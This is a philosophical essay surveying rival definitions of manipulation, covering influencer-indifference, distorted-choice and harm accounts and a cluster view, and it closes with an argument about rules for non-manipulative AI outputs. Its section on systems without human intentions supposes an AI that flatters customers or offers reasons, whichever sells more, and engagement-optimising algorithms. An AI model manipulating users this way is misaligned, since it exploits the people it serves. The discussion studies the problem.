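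He then argues against Mills from her own observation that manipulators judge reasons by whether they work, and that a bad reason can work as well as a good one. A good reason can work too, so a manipulator who cares only about results will sometimes use one.

In Trust Me, you plan to tell a friend an outrageous lie in two months' time, and you need her to trust you by then. You give her sensible advice and sound arguments, say only things that are true and easy to check, and criticise other people for lying. Shortly before the two months end, you have to leave the country for good, so you never tell the lie. Your friend has only gained from this. Gorin still thinks that you manipulated her each time you gave her a sound argument, and that she could reasonably say so if she later read your journal.

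In Global Warming, Candidate Green is running for president only because she wants to cut greenhouse gas emissions. She can't win if she campaigns mainly on that, so she finds out from pollsters what voters want, adopts the popular position on everything except emissions, argues for these positions persuasively and wins. Most of her voters oppose the climate policies she then aggressively carries out. Gorin lets us suppose that the popular policies were also the right ones, so that her voters had good reasons for what they did and acted on those reasons. He thinks she still acted manipulatively. If he is right about either case, even the broadest reading fails.

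### Replies to the last two cases

Someone could deny that these are cases of manipulation. Candidates in a democracy are supposed to pay attention to what voters want, and Green's arguments were good. This reply is more attractive if something other than manipulation can explain why her conduct seems objectionable. Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, argue that rational persuasion can be pro tanto wrong, because it can share some of the features that make manipulation and paternalism wrong. A defender of the bypass or subvert view could then say that Green wronged her voters by persuading them rationally.

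Another reply is that both cases involve deception about aims. Your friend thinks you are honest, and Green's voters misunderstand her priorities. Gorin anticipates this reply for Trust Me. He says the friend's reason to distrust you would have been that you were going to lie to her, and as it turned out you weren't. This seems to overlook that you fully intended to deceive her while you were giving her advice, so if she thought you were being honest with her, she was wrong, whatever happened later. In Global Warming the voters' mistake mattered even more, since it concerned policies that most of them opposed. A defender could say that Green subverted their deliberation by hiding something they would have wanted to weigh, and that she may have made them worse at choosing even if they chose correctly.

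Klenk has a cleaner version of the case, in which the politician isn't hiding an unpopular policy. She doesn't care about the environment, but she learns that voters do, gives them good arguments for protecting it, and wins. Klenk asks whether trickery theorists could say that she made the voters violate a norm against acting on disingenuous influence. He thinks this is nearly circular, because it would define manipulation as trying to make people violate a norm against being manipulated. In his view, the norm that matters applies to the politician rather than the voters, and requires her to have honest intentions. This is a good objection to defining manipulation by norms for the target, but it doesn't refute the simpler claim that she deceived the voters about herself, which we can explain without mentioning manipulation.

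Gorin has defended a norm against hiding your intentions from people whose interests they affect. He has also described a case, which Klenk quotes, of manipulation without hidden intentions. Adams and Wilson are competing for a promotion, and Wilson is a recovering alcoholic. Adams openly tries to make her relapse by drinking in front of her, offering her drinks and praising drunkenness. She relapses and loses the promotion. But Adams tempts Wilson rather than giving her good reasons, whereas you and Green give good reasons but hide your aims. Gorin's argument would be stronger with an example of someone who manipulates by giving good reasons and is open about why. If Green had told the voters what she cared about most, it is hard to see how she would have been manipulating them.

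The third reply is that the plan is manipulative but the single message isn't. Buying a ladder can be part of a plan to burgle a house without being burglary. Similarly, your sound arguments could be preparation for manipulating your friend, and you would manipulate her only when you told the lie. Gorin disagrees and says that the argument you give her next week is already manipulation. But "you were setting me up" would express her complaint just as well. The reply is less convincing in Green's case, because she gets what she wants without later telling a lie.

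Gorin's earlier cases refute the narrower readings. Whether the broadest one holds depends on whether hiding an aim counts as subverting someone's reasoning. A defender who says it does concedes a lot, because nothing is wrong with Green's arguments or the inferences her voters draw from them, and we can find the problem only by asking what she aims to achieve.

### Sound arguments with something left out

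Breakey (2023) argues in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* that a sincere person can also manipulate with sound arguments. For example, Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, is discussing abortion with Bob. She knows some facts about fetal development that would probably make him wary of her position, but she doesn't mention them because she thinks he would be wrong to take them that way.

Breakey calls this rational manipulation and says it occurs exactly when five conditions hold. Anna is trying to persuade Bob of something. She believes it is true and justified. She knows of accurate information that he might take as evidence against it. She deliberately leaves this information out for fear that it would mislead him. Bob has no compelling reason to expect her to leave it out.

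These conditions exclude a lot of ordinary argument. Anna may put her best points first, and if she has only five minutes she may leave the rest out, though this excuse is weaker in a long conversation. She isn't manipulating Bob if he already knows the facts, or if she omits them only to avoid wasting time on a red herring. The last condition excludes many settings where everyone expects a one-sided case, such as a sales pitch or an open quarrel. Similarly, jurors are told that the rules keep some evidence from them. Breakey thinks the difficult cases are those where expectations conflict, as when a doctor tries to persuade a patient to accept a therapy but is also responsible for obtaining informed consent. By this standard Green may not be a rational manipulator, since voters expect politicians to argue for one side. That wouldn't excuse her, because Breakey allows that arguments outside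 his definition can also be wrong.

Breakey thinks that Anna disrespects Bob's consent, his ability to reason for himself and his right to run his own life. He considers the objection that we tolerate plenty of non-rational influence, such as jingles and perfume. He replies that people can often step back from a jingle and think, but Anna has tampered with Bob's thinking itself. He also rejects the defence that Bob is responsible for his own beliefs and could have looked up the facts, because Bob has no idea that anything is missing. Breakey allows that the importance of Bob's believing the truth might justify Anna in rare and urgent cases. Even then, Bob's belief may not survive his learning what she left out.

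Anna's case is less of a problem for the bypass or subvert view than Green's, because her omission plausibly distorts Bob's deliberation. But someone who checked her arguments only for false premises and bad logic would find nothing wrong, and they couldn't tell from her sincerity whether she manipulated him.

### Indifference to reasons

If the polls had come out differently, Green would have argued just as persuasively for the opposite policies. Gorin's later account focuses on what the influencer would do if circumstances were different. In 2018, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, he defined manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". A doctor who recommends a drug because it works best would stop if a good trial showed that it didn't, while a doctor who recommends it because the manufacturer pays him would continue. Both may be giving the same excellent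 advice today, but only the first doctor's advice tracks the patient's reasons.

Jongepier and Klenk (2022) explain in *Introduction and overview of chapters* that Gorin has applied a similar idea to turning activities into games. Twitter's likes and retweets gave people game-related reasons to post that wouldn't ordinarily exist in a conversation. Gorin counts this as manipulation because it gets people to act for those reasons instead of the ones they would otherwise have.

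Klenk also defines manipulation by what the influencer fails to care about, but he focuses on the method. On his definition, you manipulate someone if you aim to get her to do, think or feel something by some method, without caring whether that method reveals to her any reasons she may have for it. You needn't want her to make a mistake. A cafeteria manager who puts salad at eye level wants the diners to eat salad, and he may well think they have good reason to. He is still manipulating them if he picked the method only because it works. Klenk compares this with bullshit, which Harry Frankfurt distinguishes from lying on the grounds that the bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true.

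Klenk considers a rival definition, closer to Gorin's, on which you manipulate people if you don't care whether the change you want is reasonable for them. He thinks this is too broad, because someone who puts up a poster describing the real benefits of a new medicine could count as a manipulator just for not caring about the ends of everyone who walks past. On Klenk's own account, whether that person is manipulating anyone depends on why he chose the poster. If he would have used a picture of a happy family had it sold more medicine, he is indifferent to whether his method reveals reasons, so he is manipulating people, even though someone else could put up the same poster without doing so.

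Klenk defends looking to the influencer by arguing that whether someone acted manipulatively should depend on what that person did. Suppose a car salesman tries to sell a more expensive car by asking the buyer to imagine his colleagues' faces when they see it, and the buyer sees through this. If manipulation had to be successfully hidden, the buyer's alertness would mean that there had been no manipulation. That requirement could also lead us to blame victims for not noticing. The argument is convincing about acting manipulatively, but it doesn't tell us what it is for someone to have been manipulated, and Klenk agrees that this needs a separate account.

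The idea of indifference is hard to make exact. *Interpersonal Manipulation* proposes two conditions and says that anyone who violates either is manipulating. The first is that you would have chosen a different method if yours hadn't revealed reasons. The second is that the method you choose would reveal reasons. Klenk adds the second to deal with an imagined Mr Spock, whom you can influence only by sending him written proofs. Proofs always reveal reasons to Spock, so you can't violate the first condition, but surely you could use proofs for nefarious purposes. But because the proofs do reveal reasons, you don't violate the second condition either. A teacher who tries hard to explain something and fails does violate it, though nobody would call her manipulative. Talk of "disregarding" reasons avoids this result but is harder to test.

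Klenk suggests testing for manipulation by asking whether the influencer would have used the same method even if it hadn't shown people any reasons. For example, the designers of the meditation app Headspace are manipulating users if they would have sent its "Mindful Moments" notifications just to keep people using the app, even if these hadn't shown users any reason to be mindful. By this standard, a great deal of commerce is manipulative, and so is much of what parents say to small children. Klenk accepts this because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong. But if he is right, finding that an app manipulates people isn't enough to show that anyone should object to it.

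Klenk first called this feature carelessness. He explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that he later switched to "indifference" because "careless" suggested a lazy person, not a trickster who plans every step. Iago takes great care over his methods but is indifferent to whether they help Othello see what he has reason to believe.

### Recklessness and unwitting manipulation

Marcia Baron had already argued in 2014 that a manipulator needn't intend to lead anyone astray. On her view, it is enough to aim to get another person to do what you want and to be reckless about how you do it, even if you aren't aware of having this aim. Her earlier work treats manipulativeness as the vice of being too ready to influence people. The opposite vice is failing to offer help or advice when you should, such as letting a drunk guest drive home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that an excessive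 readiness to influence people doesn't distinguish manipulation from coercion. This account also seems to include someone who keeps offering rational arguments after being asked to stop, which is annoying but not manipulative.

Kate Manne goes further than Baron. In her example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, Joan gives lavish presents to relatives who she thinks neglect her. The gifts make them feel guilty, and this is plausibly Joan's aim, although she doesn't consciously intend it. Manne even suggests that people can behave manipulatively while consciously intending not to.

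Manipulation doesn't seem to require a conscious and complicated plan. If it did, young children could hardly ever manipulate anyone, which most parents would dispute, and habitual manipulators would be hard to account for. So Joan may be manipulating her relatives even without such a plan, rather than just giving gifts that have an unfortunate effect. But the condition can't be so weak that every generous aunt whose relatives feel guilty is manipulating them. Joan is different because the guilt helps explain why she keeps giving, even if she would sincerely deny it.

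### How far to trust the influencer's standards

Noggle's 1996 account also defines manipulation by the influencer's state of mind, but it uses his ideals for the target rather than his indifference. One of Anne Barnhill's cases, which Klenk quotes, shows why this can be too lenient. Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father Mike thinks the city is too dangerous. He spends a weekend telling her how sick with fear her parents will be, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. Mike sincerely thinks she ought to feel extremely guilty, so on Noggle's account he is moving her toward the emotion he considers right and isn't manipulating her. Barnhill, however, uses the case as a plain example of a manipulative guilt trip.

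In *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, Micha Werner points out that Noggle's definition leaves it unclear whether influencers must base their ideals for other people on some effort to identify with them or take on their role. If this effort were required, and Mike had never tried to see the trip from Janice's side, he could no longer defend himself by saying that he sincerely thought she should feel guilty. But Werner argues that no such requirement can make the account both plausible and determinate enough if it doesn't matter whether the influencer's ideals are valid.

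Mike's case suggests why. He might try hard to imagine being Janice and still conclude that she ought to feel terrible. It is hard to see how we could say that he hadn't tried hard enough without also saying that his conclusion is wrong. But if we say that, Noggle's account loses much of its parallel with lying, since a person who sincerely repeats a falsehood isn't lying, however little he checked it.

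### Systems without human intentions

All these accounts were first developed for human influencers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a hypothetical algorithm that tests different content, layouts and notifications on a website and keeps whatever increases some behaviour, such as buying a product or voting for a candidate. The algorithm could easily end up with methods that we would call manipulative if a person had deliberately chosen them. The entry sets out several ways to describe such a case.

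If manipulation requires no intention or other state of mind in the influencer, it is hard to exclude influences that nobody would call manipulative. A heat wave, for example, can make people irritable and impair their judgment.

Or we could insist that manipulation requires intention and conclude that the algorithm doesn't manipulate anyone. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, argues that standard accounts of manipulation presuppose a manipulative intention or attitude, which we often can't identify when algorithms select what people see on social media. Graff concludes only that manipulation is the wrong diagnosis, not that there is nothing to worry about.

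A compromise is to say that machines manipulate in a looser sense, as Jessica Pepp and colleagues suggest, or that their influence is "manipulation-like", as Sven Nyholm puts it. According to Jongepier and Klenk, Pepp and her colleagues also consider asking what purpose the concept serves and revising it so that machines can genuinely manipulate us. This removes the awkwardness of saying that machines manipulate, but we would still need to know which of their many influences count as manipulation.

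Klenk's account gives a more definite answer, because the algorithm keeps whichever notifications work, regardless of whether they reveal reasons to anyone. But the account's first condition is that the influencer aims to change what the target does, thinks or feels, so we still have to attribute at least a goal to the system. It might be enough that the system has what Carroll and colleagues call an incentive, meaning that it gains reward in training by changing people.

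In the same paper, Klenk worries that machines may be unable to influence us without manipulating us, since most of them can't understand causation, let alone what it is for something to be a reason. This was more plausible before language models could set out the reasons for and against a decision in detail. But on his account, being able to give reasons isn't enough to avoid manipulation. A system trained only to increase sales might give customers good reasons or flatter them, depending on which sells more. It would then be in much the same position as Green.

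Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, separates being manipulated from manipulating. He holds that someone's mental state is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. Technology can contribute to such injustices without intending anything, so it can leave people manipulated even if no one is manipulating them. The account can therefore cover machines without assuming they have minds, but applying it requires a theory of injustice.

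Finally, we could look to the designers. They may not have wanted the algorithm to manipulate anyone, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that its influence could still count as manipulative if they didn't take enough care to prevent this. Thomas Nys and Bart Engelen, in a chapter that Jongepier and Klenk summarise, also focus on the intentions of the people behind commercial websites. They point out that these people are typically indifferent to what users want, even when their own aims happen to coincide with it. Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt are more doubtful about tracing manipulation to individuals, because they think that manipulation by systems that maximise engagement emerges from many people's actions and doesn't reflect any one person's intentions.

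If manipulation depends on the designer's negligence, there is also an odd consequence when two companies' systems send the same messages to the same kinds of people. If one company tested carefully but missed a problem that no reasonable test would have caught, and the other did no testing, only the second company's system would be manipulative. That may be a fair way to assign blame, but both companies' users received the same messages.

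## Definitions by harm or distorted choice

When two companies' systems send people the same messages, the recipients may care less about which company was negligent than about what the messages did to them. Effect-based accounts start from that concern. Someone who says that manipulation is a matter of its effects could mean that an influence is manipulative if it harms the target, or that it is manipulative if it leads her to a choice she wouldn't have made on good reflection. Or he could define manipulation in some other way and think only that its effects make it wrong.

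Under the harm definition, whether Irving manipulated Tonya depends on whether her life goes worse because she turned down the job, while under the distorted-choice definition it depends on what she would have decided if she had thought it over properly. Someone who makes only the claim about wrongness can agree with a means-based theorist that Irving manipulated her, but add that he did nothing wrong if she is happier for it.

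### Harm as a definition

Hardly anyone defends harm as a complete definition of manipulation. Jongepier and Klenk discuss the idea and doubt that it could work. Manipulation often does hurt people, and Othello ends up killing the wife he loves. But so do coercion and many events that have nothing to do with manipulation. Valerie is worse off after Cody robs her, although he never tried to manipulate her. She is also poorer after Rick persuades her to give to charity. If we count that as a harm, the definition would make even a good moral argument manipulation.

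Defining manipulation by a loss of autonomy would not distinguish it from coercion, which also reduces autonomy. Jongepier and Klenk add that manipulation can increase autonomy by bringing a person's urges into line with the desires she wants to have. A smoker who wishes she had no craving may be more autonomous after someone manipulates her into quitting.

The trouble with the harm definition is easier to see if we separate means from ends. The means can be sincere or insincere, and the end can be a benefit to the target or a mere transfer, in which one person gains at another's expense. With a car dealer as the influencer, there are four possibilities:

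| | Benefit | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| **Sincere means** | The dealer truthfully explains why a car would suit the buyer, and it does. | The dealer openly holds out for a higher price on a car the buyer was going to buy anyway. |
| **Insincere means** | The dealer invents a rival buyer to hurry someone into a car that suits her. | The dealer invents a rival buyer to make someone overpay. |

Means-based theorists judge each case by how the dealer influences the buyer, while harm theorists judge it by whether the buyer ends up worse off. They agree that the honest recommendation is not manipulation and that the lie that makes someone overpay is. But a harm theorist has to say that a dealer who harms the buyer through open bargaining manipulates them, and that a dealer who lies to sell a suitable car does not. Both verdicts seem wrong, which may be why writers who include harm in their definition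 of manipulation usually make it one condition among several.

### The choice good reflection would have produced

The distorted-choice definition has a clearer defender in the psychologist Jonathan Baron. His *A Welfarist Approach to Manipulation* (2016) proposes to amend Sunstein's definition, on which an influence is manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection. Baron thinks Sunstein needs to distinguish good reflection, which is "actively open-minded" and serves the decision maker's own goals, from bad reflection, which just bolsters an option the person already favours. On Baron's view, manipulation is meant to prevent good reflection or the choice it would have led to.

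Suppose a buyer has fallen for a sports car, and the dealer sends her home with a brochure listing forty things to like about it. She spends the whole evening thinking of more reasons to buy. The dealer seems to have engaged her capacity for deliberation. But if he gave her the brochure to keep her from asking whether she could afford the car, he is manipulating her by Baron's standard.

Baron's definition is only partly based on effects. It also refers to how the influence works, by preventing reflection, and to what the influencer intends. The target's choice is still central, because Baron wants a definition that fits a utilitarian view of why we should care about manipulation, and a utilitarian has little reason to care about good reflection except that it helps people get what they want.

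### When manipulation helps its target

Anne Barnhill's definition of manipulation, which Sunstein quotes, includes the target's interests. She defines manipulating someone as directly influencing her beliefs, desires or emotions so that she falls short of the ideals for them in ways that typically go against her interests, or are likely to in the situation at hand. Sunstein finds the idea of falling short of ideals helpful but objects to the clause about self-interest, because you might be manipulated into buying a car that you end up enjoying very much. He says this would still be manipulation, though perhaps justified.

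The example doesn't quite refute Barnhill, because her definition includes the words "typically" and "likely". Letting a salesman rush you is typically bad for you, even if you were lucky with the car. To refute her, Sunstein needs an influence that could be expected from the start to benefit the target. Klenk suggests a nudge that might help him resist booking a transatlantic flight, and so serve his aim of living carbon-neutral. He thinks at least some such nudges manipulate people. Jongepier and Klenk also mention the early stages of romance, when people flatter each other and present themselves as better than they are. They point out that these cases may be inconclusive. Even if the relationship is good for you, the flattery itself could be against your interests, because there was a better way to win you over.

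That reply doesn't help the distorted-choice definition, which has trouble with a case from Cohen. Michael thinks Rachel should stop looking for work and take a master's degree until the job market improves. His advice is excellent, and he plans to do the same himself. But Rachel has a compulsive need to do the opposite of whatever he does. So he hides his enthusiasm and explains the idea in a flat voice, and she considers it on its merits. Cohen says Michael is acting manipulatively. Yet Michael has helped Rachel reflect well, and she makes the choice that good reflection supports.

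A defender could deny that Michael is manipulating anyone, and some people will find that plausible, since he may just be tactful. Manipulation is harder to deny in one of Sunstein's examples, where an alcoholic tells his wife that he is trying to quit and that she should use any technique she can think of, including manipulation. If she then makes him feel terrible whenever he reaches for a drink, she is steering him toward the choice he has already made on reflection. Sunstein thinks the husband's consent justifies the manipulation. If the distorted-choice definition were right, there would be no manipulation to justify, and she could not manipulate him into quitting even though he asked her to.

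Baron can avoid this result if his formula describes only bad manipulation, and he does say that we need a clearer distinction between good and bad manipulation. But then the formula would only be a test for when manipulation is objectionable, and we would still need a definition that covers the good kind.

### Attempts that fail

Sunstein's definition covers failed attempts, because it refers to an "effort to influence people's choices". He also notes that a single advertising campaign can manipulate some people in its audience but not others. It may affect some people only through their automatic reactions and prompt others to think. An effect-based theorist can say that the advertiser manipulated the first group and only tried to manipulate the second.

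That seems right if the advertiser was trying to produce the effect that defines manipulation, but often he isn't. Suppose he wants to sell a thousand exercise bikes and doesn't care whether the buyers will be glad of them. He runs a frightening advertisement about heart attacks, but everyone sees through it and nobody buys one. He wasn't trying to harm anyone or to prevent a well-considered choice, since well-considered purchases would have suited him just as well. If we think he still tried to manipulate people, his indifference and his use of fear explain why better than any effect he was aiming for.

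### Honest advice and good arguments

A doctor recommends the treatment with the best record and explains the risks, but the patient dies of a rare reaction. The harm definition wrongly counts the doctor's recommendation as manipulation unless it includes a further condition. The distorted-choice definition avoids this error because the patient would also have chosen the treatment after good reflection.

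The distorted-choice definition does less well when advice is honest but mistaken. Suppose a friend sincerely tells you that the last train leaves at eleven when it leaves at ten, and you stay at a party you would otherwise have left. Whether your choice is distorted depends on what you are assumed to know when you reflect on it. If you know the timetable, you would have left, so your friend distorted your choice. If you know only what people have told you, you would have stayed, but then a liar who gave you the same wrong time wouldn't have distorted your choice either. Baron can distinguish the friend from the liar because only the liar meant to keep you from choosing well, but that is a difference in intention, and the effect on you is the same.

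Cohen describes a case in which bad arguments don't manipulate anyone. Two people realise early in a date that they aren't a match. To avoid an awkward silence, they explain abstract ideas to each other, not very carefully, and each goes home with a couple of new beliefs that rest on bad reasons. Both accept that the conversation is mainly a way to pass the time. If one of these beliefs later leads to a bad decision, good reflection would have prevented it, but it would be strange to say that one had manipulated the other.

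Good arguments cause the opposite problem. Suppose a colleague shows Tonya that rents in the other city have doubled, and she turns down the job for that reason. The colleague has changed her choice without manipulating her, so a change in what someone chooses can't be enough for manipulation. The change has to be a distortion, and we need a way to tell distortions from other changes.

### Compared with what?

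Calling a choice distorted means comparing it with another choice, the baseline. The simplest baseline is what the target would have chosen if the influencer had done nothing. By that standard, Tonya's colleague distorted her choice, and Irving did not if she would have stayed anyway, however hard he played on her fears.

A better baseline is what she would have chosen if the influencer had presented the matter fairly. This explains why the colleague did nothing wrong. But using this baseline requires defining a fair presentation, which is much the same question means-based theorists are trying to answer.

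Experiments on framing show that this question is hard to avoid. *Manipulated as a Way of Life* (Shafir, 2015) describes one by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. One group imagines being $300 richer and chooses between another $100 for certain and an even chance of $200 or nothing. Most take the certain $100. Another group imagines being $500 richer and chooses between losing $100 for certain and an even chance of losing $200 or nothing. Most of this group gamble. Yet both groups have the same options, which are to end up $400 richer for certain or to take an even chance of ending up $300 or $500 richer. Neither description is false or leaves anything out, so it is unclear which group's choice is distorted.

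Shafir also describes a study in which a South African lender sent its clients letters offering loans. Among men, a photograph of a smiling woman in the corner of the letter increased borrowing as much as cutting the monthly interest rate by 4.5 percentage points. The obvious baseline for measuring distortion seems to be the same letter without the photograph. The interest rate also changed what people did, yet nobody would suggest leaving it out to see what they really wanted. We treat the two differently because the rate, unlike the photograph, is a reason to borrow or not to borrow. So we have already sorted good influences from bad ones before we measure distortion.

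Shafir's own conclusion is more radical. People's choices always depend on details of the situation, often without their noticing, and he asks "what would a manipulation-free opportunity look like?" Klenk has a similar worry about accounts on which manipulation interferes with a person's thinking. Such accounts need a description of "normal" thinking, and he expects that giving one will be "incredibly tough" because people are always under the influence of their past and present.

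In another study that Shafir reports, people who considered one cause at a time were willing to pay more to protect Australian mammals than to provide skin cancer checks for farm workers. When they compared the two directly, most preferred the checks. Baron has more reason than most to treat the direct comparison as the baseline, because an open-minded person looks for alternatives. But his reason would be that comparing is a better way to think, not anything about the mammals or the farm workers. This kind of distorted-choice definition is close to a means-based account on which manipulation subverts the target's deliberation. The two differ mainly when the target's deliberation goes wrong but she still makes the right choice.

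### Behaviour that an injustice explains

On Klenk's account of what it is to be manipulated, an injustice must explain the target's behaviour in the right way. The account doesn't depend on what she would have chosen on good reflection. Iago wronged Othello by influencing him without caring whether Othello saw any real reasons, and that wrong explains why Othello believes that Desdemona is unfaithful. If Othello had got the same belief from a bad dream, his behaviour would be tragic but not manipulated. If Desdemona really had been unfaithful, Othello could still complain about how he came to believe it. On this account, people can therefore be manipulated into true beliefs and good choices.

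The difficulty is in the words "in the right way". Klenk takes an example from David Enoch in which a kidnapper keeps a woman in a cellar that contains almost nothing but a piano. She starts playing to pass the time and comes to love it. An injustice led to her passion, but nobody manipulated her into it. Klenk argues that this is because the passion would have arisen in similar circumstances without the injustice. For example, she might have come to love the piano just as much if she had chosen to spend a winter alone with one.

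But Othello might also have been just as jealous if an honest friend had misunderstood what happened with the handkerchief and told him about it, and nobody would have wronged him. To get the right answer in both cases, we have to decide which similar circumstances count, which is the baseline problem again. Klenk acknowledges that he would need to say more about what makes an explanation relevant.

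Klenk's account also covers cases that other accounts of manipulation don't usually discuss. Vasanti, one of the women Martha Nussbaum describes in her work on India, came to think after years in an abusive marriage that abuse was a normal part of a woman's life. Klenk thinks her attitude is manipulated, whether or not anyone intended her to have it. Many people would say instead that she was oppressed. His account also requires an injustice in every case of being manipulated, even by harmless flirting. He replies that the injustice may be trivial, but in such cases it is hard to identify except by pointing to the manipulative behaviour itself, so his account of being manipulated depends on his account of manipulating.

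### A cluster of features

Cohen concludes that neither the process nor the outcome can define manipulation alone. His examples above show manipulation with good outcomes. He also describes a speaker who gives a valid formal proof, expecting that his listener won't be able to follow it and will be too embarrassed to admit this, even to himself. The listener ends up confused, as the speaker planned. Requiring both a bad process and a bad outcome would be too strict, because some cases of manipulation lack one or the other.

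In a later chapter of the same book, *Manipulation: The Anatomy*, Cohen therefore treats manipulation as a cluster concept. He lists ten criteria, none of which is necessary. The more of them an influence meets, the closer it is to a typical case of manipulation. Some concern the influencer: the kind and intensity of his intention, whether he acts for his own sake, and whether the target is a pawn in a larger plan. Others concern how the influence works, such as getting into the target's head, exploiting a psychological vulnerability, bypassing or subverting rational control, and not being transparent. The effect on the target is also a criterion, as is whether people had little reason to expect such an influence in the situation.

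This explains why effects seem relevant to manipulation even though no effect is required. Irving's talk of loneliness is a more typical case of manipulation if it ruins Tonya's career, but it could still be manipulation if she were happy to have stayed. However, the list doesn't settle many disputes. Cohen thinks we recognise manipulation by a kind of perception, which determines which combinations of criteria are enough. If you and I perceive Michael's flat voice differently, the ten criteria may help us describe our disagreement without showing who is right. Jongepier and Klenk point out that on views like this, where no feature is common to all manipulation, there can't be one moral reason that counts against all of it.

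Evidence about how ordinary speakers use the word "manipulation" is limited. Klenk reports an unpublished experiment that he ran with Xun Liu and Hancock. They gave people short descriptions of typical cases of manipulation, such as Othello's, and asked whether the target had been deceived, harmed, played or unconsciously influenced. Participants agreed that these were cases of manipulation but disagreed significantly about which of these conditions made them so.

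Klenk argues that this result supports his account. He reasons that humans evolved to notice when others cheat them, so most people are unlikely to be wrong about what manipulation is, and injustice could be what their different answers have in common. But people can apply a concept well without knowing what unifies its cases, just as they can speak grammatically without being able to state the rules. The result fits Cohen's view at least as well, because if manipulation is a cluster of features, we would expect people to pick different ones.

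The experiment also provides little evidence about whether people classify by means or by effects, because a typical case involves both. Othello is deceived, harmed, played and influenced in ways he doesn't notice. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to keep Iago's methods the same while varying whether Othello ends up better or worse off, and then keep the outcome the same while varying the methods. Jongepier and Klenk urge caution even about better surveys, since "manipulation" may be a technical concept that takes some expertise to grasp.

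### When effects determine only whether it is wrong

Some people who reject effect-based definitions still think effects explain what is wrong with manipulation. Sunstein gives the fullest version of this argument. Adults usually know their own situation, constraints and tastes better than anyone else, so their lives generally go better if they make their own decisions. A manipulator interferes with those decisions without this knowledge. He also probably has his own agenda, since otherwise he could have informed or persuaded them. A norm against manipulation will therefore usually make people better off.

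On this argument, the norm against manipulation is a rule of thumb that generally works well but can lead to serious errors. Sunstein imagines a manipulator who knows everything relevant, never makes mistakes, and cares only about the welfare of the people he manipulates. Someone who cares only about welfare should celebrate him, with the one qualification that any distress people feel on discovering the manipulation also counts. Sunstein thinks such manipulators are rare, but some real cases come close. There may be no time to explain, the target may be a small child, or graphic warnings on cigarette packets may save many lives that plain facts would not.

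In *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025), a chapter of his recent book, Sunstein argues that manipulation is wrong on two separate grounds, only one of which concerns welfare. The first is that it insults people's dignity and deprives them of agency. The second, the welfare ground, is that it replaces their choices with those of outsiders who are likely to lack critical information. Only the second ground disappears when the manipulator is well informed and benevolent.

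Shafir disputes the premise that people know best. He says most people would do much better if an expert with the right incentives and training spent their money for them. He thinks that when well-meaning people refuse to manipulate, they leave everyone to be manipulated by less scrupulous people, and that we should be more willing to manipulate for good ends. His evidence shows that people's choices are less stable than Mill supposed, but not that a given manipulator would choose better for them. He also admits that finding someone with the right incentives is not trivial. Sunstein's argument depends only on the claim that most manipulators would choose worse for people than those people would choose for themselves.

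If Sunstein is right about welfare, even a perfect definition of manipulation would be only a rough guide to what matters to a welfarist. A developer whose system never manipulated anyone could still leave some users worse off than a kind, well-informed manipulator would.

Gibert (2023), in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, also denies that manipulation is wrong in itself, but she doesn't appeal to welfare. She sets aside cases where manipulation is wrong only because it has other bad effects, and asks what else could make it wrong. Her answer, which she calls the Reductive View, is that manipulation is wrong if, only if, and because it influences someone's practical reasoning, other than by giving additional reasons, in a way that infringes some other right that person has against interference (quoted in Parmer 2024, *Manipulation in Work and Play*).

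Gibert's argument relies on cases in which someone makes another person's reasoning worse without seeming to wrong him. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits first so that the sweaters and ties will seem cheap afterwards. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing it safe, and the opponent starts taking foolish shots. A negotiator gets a hostage taker to surrender by playing on his fragile masculinity. Gibert thinks none of them has done anything that calls for an apology.

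Parmer replies that the morality of such tactics in legal advocacy, negotiation and games is disputed. Even if they are permissible, he says, that could be because competitive conventions allow what would otherwise be wrong. The hostage taker isn't owed an apology for being manipulated, but he isn't owed one for being locked up either, and locking people up is normally wrong. This is a good reply to the hostage case, but the saleswoman is harder for Parmer to explain, because her customer may not think of shopping as a competition and hasn't done anything to forfeit his rights.

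The two also disagree about Molly, who wants to date Tom and knows that her friend Sue does too. Molly tells him truthfully that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping that Tom, who isn't tall, will conclude that Sue isn't interested in him. Gibert says that Molly infringes Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer objects that Gibert has no general theory of such rights and is adding this one to save her view. He also doubts that any theory could forbid misleading people while permitting manipulating them. But Gibert's diagnosis explains why Tom could complain even if he and Molly turned out to be very happy together, which is hard to explain by appeal to welfare alone.

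## What an output rule would need in order to define non-manipulation

A developer who is convinced that effects don't define manipulation may conclude that there is no need to study users at all. The reasoning would go like this:

1. Whether an influence is manipulative depends on its means and not on its results.
2. We can identify the means by reading the output.
3. The rule prohibits all manipulative means.
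4. So an output that passes the rule isn't manipulative.

The conclusion follows only if "means" has the same sense throughout. On a means-based account, the means is how a message acts on the target's deliberation. But by reading an output, we can identify only its wording, its claims and perhaps a familiar technique. "Your mother will be all alone at Christmas" may inflate one person's guilt and remind another of something she had forgotten to consider, and we can't tell which from the sentence alone. We could instead call the wording itself the means, but then a means-based theorist would have no reason to agree that manipulation depends on the means alone.

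### Soundness and completeness

A rule is sound if it blocks everything manipulative, and complete if it allows everything innocent. The developer claims only soundness, but a rule that fully specifies non-manipulation must be both. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a rule that blocks every message is sound and a rule that blocks none is complete. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) make a similar point about truthfulness in *Truthful AI*. A system that says nothing never says anything false, so we should also want it to state truths when asked. They compare avoiding falsehoods and stating truths to soundness and completeness in logic.

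If the same message can be manipulative in one setting and innocent in another, no rule that depends only on the message can be both sound and complete. Such a rule must either allow the message in both settings, which makes it unsound because it permits manipulation, or block it in both, which makes it incomplete because it also prevents an innocent use.

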